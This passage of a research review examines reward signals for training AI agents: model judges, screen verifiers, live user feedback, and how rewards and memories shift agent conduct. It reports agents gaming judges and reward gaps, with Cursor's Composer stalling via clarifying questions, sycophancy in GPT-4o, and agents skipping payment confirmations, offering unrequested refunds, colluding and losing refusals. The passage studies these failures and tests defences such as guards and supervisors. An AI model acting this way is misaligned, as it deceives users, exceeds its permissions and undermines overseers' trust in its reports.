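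Automatic review can help find bad translations, but people still have to check its warnings. On a set of 92 problems chosen to test error detection, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

### What each check costs

The studies measure the resources they need in different units. CARE needs about 3,500 labels for each pass through DAPO-17k, and the price of a label depends on who can solve the problem. The classifiers need little compute. Training Qwen3-4B took 22.2 hours with CARE and 20.5 hours with random selection with the unlabelled problems excluded.

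With Qwen2.5-7B, a training step on 128 problems took about 100 seconds with true answers. Proof checking added about 200 seconds per step, or 1.6 seconds per problem, when every answer was new. A 72-billion-parameter judge added about 80 seconds per step. Storing earlier verdicts reduces the added time as answers start to repeat. T3RL's code checks used 61% more tokens than plain voting with the same number of rollouts, but this figure doesn't convert directly into seconds or labels.

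A proof can replace a label only where someone can state the task formally. In mathematics, machine-checked proof now reaches the hardest problems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts can examine one famous statement closely, but nobody does this for thousands of training questions.

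Most agent tasks have no formal statement of success. If a user asks an agent to move a meeting to a time that suits everyone, a program can check that the calendar has changed, but a formal statement would also have to define what suits each person, including preferences nobody has written down.

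## Rewards for agents that act: users, screens and model judges

When an agent books a table or fixes a program, the reward has to come from the changed state of the computer and perhaps the user's reaction, because there is no short answer to check automatically against a key. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two difficulties for agents that work through a graphical user interface (GUI), taking screenshots as input and producing clicks and typing. Much of what determines success, such as the contents of files and databases, may never appear on the screen. The reward also usually comes only once, after 50 to 200 steps, and does not show which steps helped.

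Benchmarks avoid this problem with handwritten checks. OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real desktop computer, and AndroidWorld, a similar set for phones, use a program written for each task to inspect the final state. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, point out that such a program can reject a valid solution its author didn't foresee and may stop working when the application changes. Its stored answer can also go out of date, for example when a company appoints a new chief executive. They compared these checks with a strong AI judge on about 1,000 recorded attempts. The two disagreed on 71, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from the judge agreed with the judge on 48.

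A model can also write the checking programs. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, generated checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct work, while the official ones more often accepted wrong work. On another benchmark, a model given extra evidence and rules, but no principles for writing checks, added tests that rejected correct solutions. Nobody has yet trained an agent on these generated checkers.

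### The next state as a reward

A system called OpenClaw-RL, from March 2026, takes its reward from whatever follows an action. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, call this the *next state*. It can be a user's reply, a tool's output or a new screen. The system works as follows:

1. The policy replies to a user or calls a tool, and a server records the action together with the next state.
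2. A judge model reads both and votes several times, each time giving +1, 0 or −1. The most common vote becomes the reward. A passing test suggests +1, while an error message or a user repeating the request suggests −1.
3. The judge also decides whether the next state contains a usable correction. If it does, the judge condenses it into a short hint. "You should have checked the file first" is an example of such a correction.
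4. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and has a model, normally the policy itself, recompute the probabilities of the tokens in the recorded response.
5. One update combines the vote, which applies to the whole response, with the changes in token probabilities.

Judging and training run on separate servers, so users don't have to wait for them.

The hint gives each candidate token v its own advantage:

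A_v = w_v · clip(log π(v | prompt + hint) − log π(v | prompt), −C, C)

The weight w_v is the policy's original probability for the token, rescaled so that the probabilities of its four most likely tokens sum to 1. The clip limits how much any one token can change. Suppose a response could begin with a bold-text mark (probability 0.5), the word "The" (0.3) or two other tokens (0.1 and 0.05). A hint to avoid bold text lowers the first probability to 0.05 and raises the second to 0.6. With C = 1, the advantages are about −0.53 for the mark and +0.22 for "The". A vote of −1 would discourage the whole response without singling out the bold text as the problem.

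A poor hint can do more harm than a poor vote because it changes many probabilities at once. The system therefore gives priority to hints that leave the policy's most likely tokens mostly the same. When hints were chosen at random instead, training Qwen3-32B on hints and votes together was no faster than training it on votes alone.

Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how many sessions the agent needed before its first response met a user's preferences three times in a row. These are averages over three users and five trials with a 4-billion-parameter model:

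| Method | One agent shared by all users | A separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 sessions |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored notes) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints are informative but rare, which probably explains why learning from them alone was slow. For a separate agent, changing the weights had no real advantage over keeping notes.

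Another language model simulated the users, playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher working with grade-school maths problems. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, which meant no bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers. The assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted friendly phrases such as "well done!". None of these criteria depends on whether the homework or the grading was correct. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can quickly learn the style a consistent user wants, but it doesn't show that the agent learned to do the work better. Real users are also less consistent than the simulated ones, and many leave without commenting.

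In longer tasks, Wang, Chen and colleagues added the judge's step-by-step votes to a reward for the verified final outcome. An agent solving maths problems with tools succeeded 25% of the time with both rewards and 19% with the outcome reward alone, a difference of about two problems on AIME 2024. A computer-use agent succeeded 33% of the time with both and 31% with the outcome reward alone, measured on tasks from the training set. Since a program still checked the outcome, these results don't show how well the votes would work alone.

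### Judging what happened on a screen

*ZeroGUI* (2025) describes a system that uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, instead of handwritten checks. The model generates the tasks and judges the attempts. The system runs the judge several times on each attempt and gives a reward only if every verdict is positive.

Requiring unanimous verdicts reduces false approvals but misses more successes. Suppose one attempt in five succeeds, and a judge approves 80% of successes and 20% of failures. Half of the approved attempts are then failures. If three independent verdicts must all be positive, the judge approves 51% of successes and fewer than 1% of failures, so 94% of approved attempts are real successes. Youden's J falls from 0.60 to 0.50, but the standard deviation of the rewards (σ) falls more, so the gap between the average advantages of successes and failures (J/σ)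 grows by about a quarter. However, the three verdicts come from the same model looking at the same screenshots, so a screen that misleads the model once may well do so all three times. The rule then helps much less.

Other judges are designed to find better evidence. WebJudge, which Tianci Xue and colleagues introduced in 2025, lists what the task requires, picks out the relevant screenshots and then gives a verdict. An experiment by Wan and colleagues suggests why this selection helps. They first gave a judge only the screenshot that settled each case. When they added others from the same attempt, the share of approved attempts that had really succeeded fell from 56% to 45%. Adding images of random noise that took up as much space did not have this effect.

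Wan and colleagues' own judge, SeekJudge, converts every step into a few lines of text, then queries one screenshot at a time for up to eight rounds. A single 9-billion-parameter model does all of this. They trained it mostly on the outputs of larger models, whose instructions they had tuned partly on about 20 attempts scored by a person.

Screenshots don't always show whether an agent completed its task. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to take two photos. Even a person looking at its screenshots might be unable to tell whether the photos exist. In ProRe, a general-purpose model works out what to check, in this case whether the gallery contains two new photos. A second agent then opens the gallery to find out. The general-purpose model compares this finding with the record of the original attempt and judges whether the attempt succeeded.

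Looking something up is usually easier than doing the task. On AndroidWorld, the same agent succeeded at 66.7% of lookups, in about 6 steps each, and at 53.6% of the original tasks, in about 15 steps each. In one comparison, a judge without lookups accepted about 16% of failures and rejected about 6% of successes. The full system lowered both rates to about 5%. Adding only simple lookups made the judge accept fewer failures but more than doubled the share of successes it rejected, so the agent also needed good instructions about what to look for.

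*VeriCUA* (2026) trains the judge to investigate in this way, but each finished attempt allows only one investigation, because a judge that clicks around in an application may change the state it is checking. A judge of written reasoning doesn't have this problem, since it can start again from the same text.

### How far judges agree with people

Dai and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.7% for ProRe, but they measured it against verdicts from the benchmarks' own programs, not from people. High accuracy also means little when success is rare, as with all-zero rewards on AIME. One agent in their tests succeeded at only 7.9% of tasks, and several existing judges were about 93% accurate on that agent even though they were poor at recognizing its successes.

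AgentRewardBench, a set of recorded attempts by web agents, has human labels. Wan and colleagues compare their results on it with published ones:

| Judge | Approved attempts that people called successful | Successful attempts that the judge approved |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| WebJudge with OpenAI's o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% |
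| SeekJudge | 74.2% | 79.2% |

The rules missed 44% of the successes, more than twice as many as SeekJudge, but their approvals were more often correct. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that WebJudge agreed with human annotators 90% of the time in the paper's own system. This doesn't contradict the table, because the tasks were different and agreement also counts correct rejections.

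People don't always agree either. Wan and colleagues collected 278 difficult attempts and had their labels checked repeatedly. An independent expert who saw the same evidence as the judges matched the final labels 80.9% of the time. Some disagreement between a judge and a person therefore comes from ambiguous tasks or incomplete evidence.

### Training on a judge's verdicts

A more direct test of a judge is to train an agent on its verdicts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) compares several judges by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on 6,000 generated tasks. Before this training, the agent completed 22.4% of tasks in a corrected version of OSWorld, and training with any of the judges improved on that. The best judge, VAGEN, investigates the environment as ProRe does. The agent trained with it reached 34.3%, 3.8 points higher than the one trained with ProRe.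 The reported comparison includes no run with handwritten rules or coin-toss rewards, so it shows which judges were better but not how much of the improvement required an informative reward.

Wan and colleagues compared SeekJudge with handwritten rules as a source of rewards. They trained two agents on three groups of OSWorld tasks, with 12 to 24 training and test tasks in each group, and used the rules to measure success on the test tasks. Agents trained with SeekJudge scored an average of 3.3 points higher than agents trained with the rules, with a standard error of 1.15 points. Most of the advantage came from one agent. For the other, Qwen3-VL-8B, the difference was only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

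Rule-based rewards gave the highest success rate on the training tasks, but on new tasks they led to lower scores under those same rules than SeekJudge did, so part of what the agents learned may not have carried over. SeekJudge also gives partial credit, which helps when every attempt at a task fails. But on slide-editing tasks, a yes-or-no version of SeekJudge also led to better results than the rules, so partial credit can't be the whole explanation.

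However, SeekJudge relied on rules before training, when Wan and colleagues used rule-based verdicts on about 1,000 attempts to calibrate its scores. In one test without this calibration, the agent still scored 6.1 points higher than with rule-based rewards.

During training, they recorded the verdicts of both the judge and the rules on every attempt. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B over 75 training steps:

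| Source of the reward | Rise in approval by that source | Rise in success according to the rules | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 25.6% |

CUAJudge's approval rose almost twice as much as that of any other source, but the rules confirmed only a sixth of the rise. CUAJudge approved fewer attempts than the rules did at the start of training and many more at the end, so a developer who had measured its errors only at the start would have thought it strict. Because the rules miss some successes, part of the unconfirmed rise could be real, but the low test score suggests that most of it was not. A policy can learn to win a judge's approval without doing the task by triggering the judge's systematic errors.

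### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues corrected maths rewards for estimated error rates. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied a similar correction in June 2026 to a judge that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. They set aside a third of their own tasks, labelled the outcomes and estimated the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. The corrected reward is

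r_corrected = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

where r is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and the denominator is Youden's J. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.3, approval becomes 1.5 and rejection becomes −0.17. The average corrected reward is then exactly 1 for successful attempts and 0 for failed ones.

Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate agent for each operating system with PPO:

| Test set | Untrained agent | Judge's verdicts as given | Corrected verdicts |
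|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| Linux (OSWorld) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Correction added 5.1 points on average. But the formula still gives all approved attempts one reward and all rejected attempts another. When the same pair of error rates applies to every attempt at a task, correction would have no effect under GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. Under PPO, advantages still depend on the scale of the rewards unless the software normalizes them, so correction can act like a higher learning rate.

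There is a clearer reason to correct the rewards when one agent trains on all three operating systems, because the judge's error rates differ between systems and the formula puts the rewards on a common scale. Yet correction added only 1.6 points on average in that setting. The larger gains for agents trained separately on each system may therefore come from bigger updates or from chance, which can't be ruled out because the results include no estimate of variation between runs.

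Even the uncorrected verdicts improved all three agents. On Linux, the judge missed about half of the successes and accepted about a quarter of the failures, so its J was only about 0.23. According to the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a positive J is enough for learning as long as the errors are random. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the error rates may change as the agent reaches new kinds of screens, which would make the correction inaccurate.

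These experiments qualify Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 finding that there were no training studies of verifier errors in long agent tasks. In February, *Agentic Reward Modeling* had compared judges by training agents with them, and in June, Sumyk and Kosovan had measured a judge's error rates and trained on its verdicts. A controlled experiment like the one Egashira and colleagues did with arithmetic still seems to be missing.

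### Approval from live users

A user's reaction is another way to judge an agent's work, and it can also differ from whether the work succeeded. A customer may thank an agent for a booking and discover a week later that it is for the wrong day. A programmer may reject correct code because of its style. How well approval tracks success depends on what the user can check before reacting. A policy can raise approval by improving its work or by changing only how the work looks.

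On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the combined changes in the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

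The update looked good in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release because users had liked the model. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

The A/B test could not independently check the ratings, because it also measured what users liked, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The account doesn't prove that the ratings caused the change, since the update also altered memory and used newer data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The model also wasn't learning continuously from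 conversations, because OpenAI trained the update before releasing it.

The company Cursor trains its code-completion system, Cursor Tab, on live use, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Behdin and colleagues report that this training led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers had about as many occasions to see suggestions, they accepted almost the same number as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit to users was fewer unwanted interruptions, and these results don't show that the accepted code was better.

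The company later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. They collect billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, convert users' responses into rewards and update the weights. Before releasing the new version, they run a set of tests to catch any serious loss of ability. Even with such fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a very large batch.

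In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. An edit staying in the codebase is better evidence of success than a programmer accepting it, because people have had time to run the code. But faulty code can also survive if nobody tests it. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which could have made users more forgiving.

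Converting reactions into rewards also caused problems. At first, the training data left out responses with invalid tool calls, so an invalid call could never lower the reward. The part of the reward based on edits also did not penalize the agent for code it avoided writing. Composer learned to exploit both gaps, and the team closed them by counting invalid calls as failures and changing the reward for edits. The team noticed the second problem because it was monitoring how often the agent edited files, a measure separate from the reward.

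Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such failures are harder to hide in live training than in simulated training, because real users have work to finish and will notice. This is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less convincing for faults that users can't see or that they enjoy. In GPT-4o's A/B test, for example, people liked the faulty model. Longer tasks will change the feedback again. Composer's users currently react within about an hour of an edit, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets fewer reactions, each to a complete result. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be clearer, but each reaction will also cover much more work, so a user who approves the result may have checked only a small part of it.

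## How reward-driven learning can change an agent's conduct

A reward can be wrong because it measures its target badly, as when a judge approves a failed attempt. A better verifier fixes this kind of measurement error, but not a specification error, where the target leaves out something that matters, such as a rule or a user's privacy, even if the reward measures that target perfectly.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the *proxy gap* as r* − r̃, where r* is what developers actually want and r̃ is the reward they train on. Let r_s be the reward that a perfect verifier would give for the task as written. The gap then splits into two parts:

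r* − r̃ = (r* − r_s) + (r_s − r̃)

The specification error is r* − r_s, and the measurement error is r_s − r̃.

Suppose an agent pays invoices and must ask the user to confirm each payment. It gets a reward of 1 if the payment goes through by the end of the day. In four of eight rollouts it asks, and only two of those payments go through in time because the user is slow to answer. In the other four it skips the question, and all four payments go through. The verifier checks the payments without error, so Youden's J is 1 for the task as written. Under GRPO, each success has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73, so the average is −0.58 for rollouts that ask and +0.58 for rollouts that skip. The policy therefore learns to skip the confirmation. A less accurate verifier would only have slowed this learning.

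If the reward also required the user's confirmation, only the two confirmed payments would earn it, and the averages would swap. The program would then have to detect whether the user had really confirmed, and any mistakes it made would be measurement errors.

An agent can learn the same habit without any change to its weights, for example by saving a note that payments go through faster if it doesn't ask.

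### Learning to act and forgetting to refuse

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for self-evolution that leads to unintended and harmful results. They tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow. In one memory test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 ordinary programming problems in three rounds and saved strategies from them. Before it had any memories, the agent refused 99.4% of 160 requests for malicious code. With the saved memories, it refused 54.4%, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of its responses with memories were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

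The memories came from ordinary software work, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect. The prompt with memories was also much longer and told the agent to use earlier strategies to complete the current task.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer prompt alone could explain such a change. They let agents build up memories from harmless web tasks and then gave them harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the requests without memories, 51% with them, and 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. Across the five models compared, memories raised the rate by 5 to 16 percentage points and the extra instructions raised it by 0 to 3. Zhao and colleagues explain that agents learn from memories of successful tasks how to proceed, but not when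 to stop.

Improving an agent's performance on harmless tasks can make it more likely to act unsafely on harmful requests. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five models written skills, which are reusable instructions for carrying out a type of task. Over 100 steps, an editing model revised the skills, using only results on harmless tasks to choose between versions. Accuracy on harmless tasks rose by an average of 9.6 points, but the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action also rose, by 4.9 points.

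In all three studies, someone still has to make a harmful request. The studies show that an agent can become more willing to comply, but not that it starts to misbehave during ordinary work.

### Scenarios in which misconduct pays

Shao and colleagues also tested whether memories of past ratings could mislead an agent. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three remembered successes and three failures. In the customer service cases, for example, refunds had earned high ratings, so an agent might offer a refund nobody had requested. The seven models tested gave no unsafe responses without the memories, but an average of 71.8% of their responses were unsafe with them.

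Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct built up its own memories over 100 simulated customer conversations. Its conduct was stable until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each measurement of its conduct used only ten test questions.

The tests rewarded misconduct by design. One published prompt has a simulated customer give a high score only if a salesperson lies about what a drone can do. An agent that learns to lie under this reward is responding correctly to the feedback. The tests show that capable models will follow such feedback, but they can't show how often real customers give it.

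The same limitation applies to the alignment tipping process, a term from October 2025 for the point at which rewards after release outweigh what an agent learned in training. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) changed only the prompt's history of earlier choices and their rewards.

In their single-agent test, a model could solve a maths problem directly, with a penalty of 0.2, or use a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. The reward for a correct answer was 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of success by at least 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 on a hard one. The researchers tested each model on hard problems, first with no history and then after up to five easy problems. They had trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool, one with GRPO and one with direct preference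 optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

| Model | Tool use, no history | Tool use, after five easy problems | Accuracy, no history | Accuracy, after five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

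Solving problems without a tool made sense on easy problems, but the models carried the habit over to hard ones. This is a failure of learning, but it breaks no rule. Reduced tool use can't explain all of the lost accuracy, because the DPO version's accuracy had already fallen to 52.9% after a single easy problem, when its tool use had barely changed.

In a group test, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided whether to collude. In a typical game, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while the other agents' capital stayed the same. Colluding was therefore profitable on average whenever success was more likely than failure. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. Over three rounds, the agents moved towards the choice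 that the payoffs favoured, with collusion spreading when two or four colluders were enough and declining, often almost to zero, when six or eight were needed.

Han and colleagues conclude that current alignment training gives limited protection, but one of their tests is evidence against this. Eight agents on two opposing sides negotiated over a number for six rounds. Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that didn't favour their own side, while a version of Qwen3-4B trained with DPO rarely did so in any round. However, the test also counted leaving the number unchanged as failing to favour one's own side, though a negotiator may have good reason to do that.

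### Ordinary feedback without an attacker

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to the invoice example. It simulates a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Three models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, could update their standing instructions, their memory procedures or their tools, one kind at a time, while their weights stayed fixed. They received feedback on whether they had completed each task but none on safety. The researchers then stopped the updates and gave the agents new tasks, all of which could be completed safely.

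On the final set of tests, updating raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%. The updated agents had safety failures on 316 of 720 tests, and agents that had never updated had none. They had none because the researchers searched for cases where only the updated agent failed. Across all the candidate tests from this search, the updated agents failed on 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) and the never-updated agents failed on 833 (24.3%). This difference of about eight points is a better estimate of the effect, although it still comes from a search for failures.

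Some agents treated pressure for speed or completeness as permission to skip confirmations. One wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. On the final tests, agents that updated their tools failed most often (55.8%), compared with 38.8% for those that updated their instructions and 37.1% for those that updated their memory. A faulty tool can repeat the same mistake every time the agent uses it.

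Nobody designed SEABench's tasks to reward harm, so its results are better evidence of specification error than those of the refund and collusion tests. However, the work is still simulated, and Kimi K2.5 judged every result, including its own.

### Changes to the weights and external supervision

In June 2026, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tested whether training the weights makes a model more easily misled by remembered rewards. They used two existing systems that write their own problems. R-Zero trains on majority votes, while Absolute Zero checks answers by running Python. The researchers then used the test with misleading memories from Shao and colleagues and measured how often each model resisted them:

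| Original model | System | Before self-training | After self-training | With fixed written rules | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Absolute Zero | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Absolute Zero | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Absolute Zero | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
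| Qwen3-4B-Base | R-Zero | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | R-Zero | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

Resistance fell in five of the six models, by 5 to 27 points, although they had trained on self-written problems and not on customer service. The smaller changes amount to only two or three test cases. However, the two R-Zero models became less likely to comply with harmful requests. The average success rate of attacks fell from 20.1% to 16.0% for one and from 19.2% to 12.8% for the other.

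ANCHOR adds a separate language model as a supervisor during training. The supervisor reviews the proposed problems, reasoning, answers and results, and points out faults without supplying solutions. The system then adds a summary of these comments to the policy's prompt for the next step.

Resistance was higher with ANCHOR than with fixed written rules for all six models, but three still ended below their original level. Average maths and coding scores stayed within two points of those from ordinary self-training, and the time per training step ranged from 1% shorter to 16% longer. Comments on the results mattered most, and leaving them out lowered performance by an average of 14.3% across five measures.

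However, the supervisor's instructions already described the failure in the test. They warned against overcompensating to satisfy past preferences and used a refund as an example. The gains therefore don't show that a supervisor would notice a kind of misconduct that its instructions don't describe.

### Checking memories, skills and actions

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. When Shao and colleagues tested this, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Unsafe responses in the cases with misleading ratings fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusals, which reduced compliance with harmful requests but also made the agent fail more harmless tasks.

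A developer can also inspect what the agent saves. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents malicious tasks and found that the resulting skills could cause harm in later tasks that were themselves harmless. Their system, SafeEvolve, checks each skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent retrieves it for a later task. Harm in new sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, although removing unsafe steps also made some skills less useful. A second version, which tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it, reduced harm by 16 points and kept task completion within 1.3 points of the level without any checks.

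Another approach, tested by Zhang and colleagues, is to have a guard check each proposed tool call before it takes effect. The guard reduced the rate of unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 points on three benchmarks, and the agents kept some of the accuracy they had gained from skills. In the invoice example, the payment software could reject any payment without a recorded confirmation. Skipping the question would then earn no reward, even if the reward signal did not check for confirmations.

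Das and colleagues monitored the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% after changes to tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the code of a tool it calls.

### What would count as evidence from deployment

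To show that rewards had changed an agent's conduct in real use, a developer would need to choose a rule in advance, record every occasion on which it applied, and count violations using a source independent of the reward. A random group of users would keep a version that doesn't learn, to rule out changes in what people ask for as the explanation. Removing the suspect memory or restoring the earlier weights should then reduce violations. None of the experiments on misevolution, alignment tipping, SEABench or ANCHOR took place in deployment.

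Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is the closest example because it learned from real users through changes to its weights. Jackson and colleagues report that, besides exploiting the gap for invalid tool calls, it learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions. Counting how often an agent checks with the user can therefore mislead as a measure of caution, since Composer's questions had become a way to avoid being marked down for bad code. Cursor hasn't published a comparison with a version that didn't learn or a measure of the harm to users.
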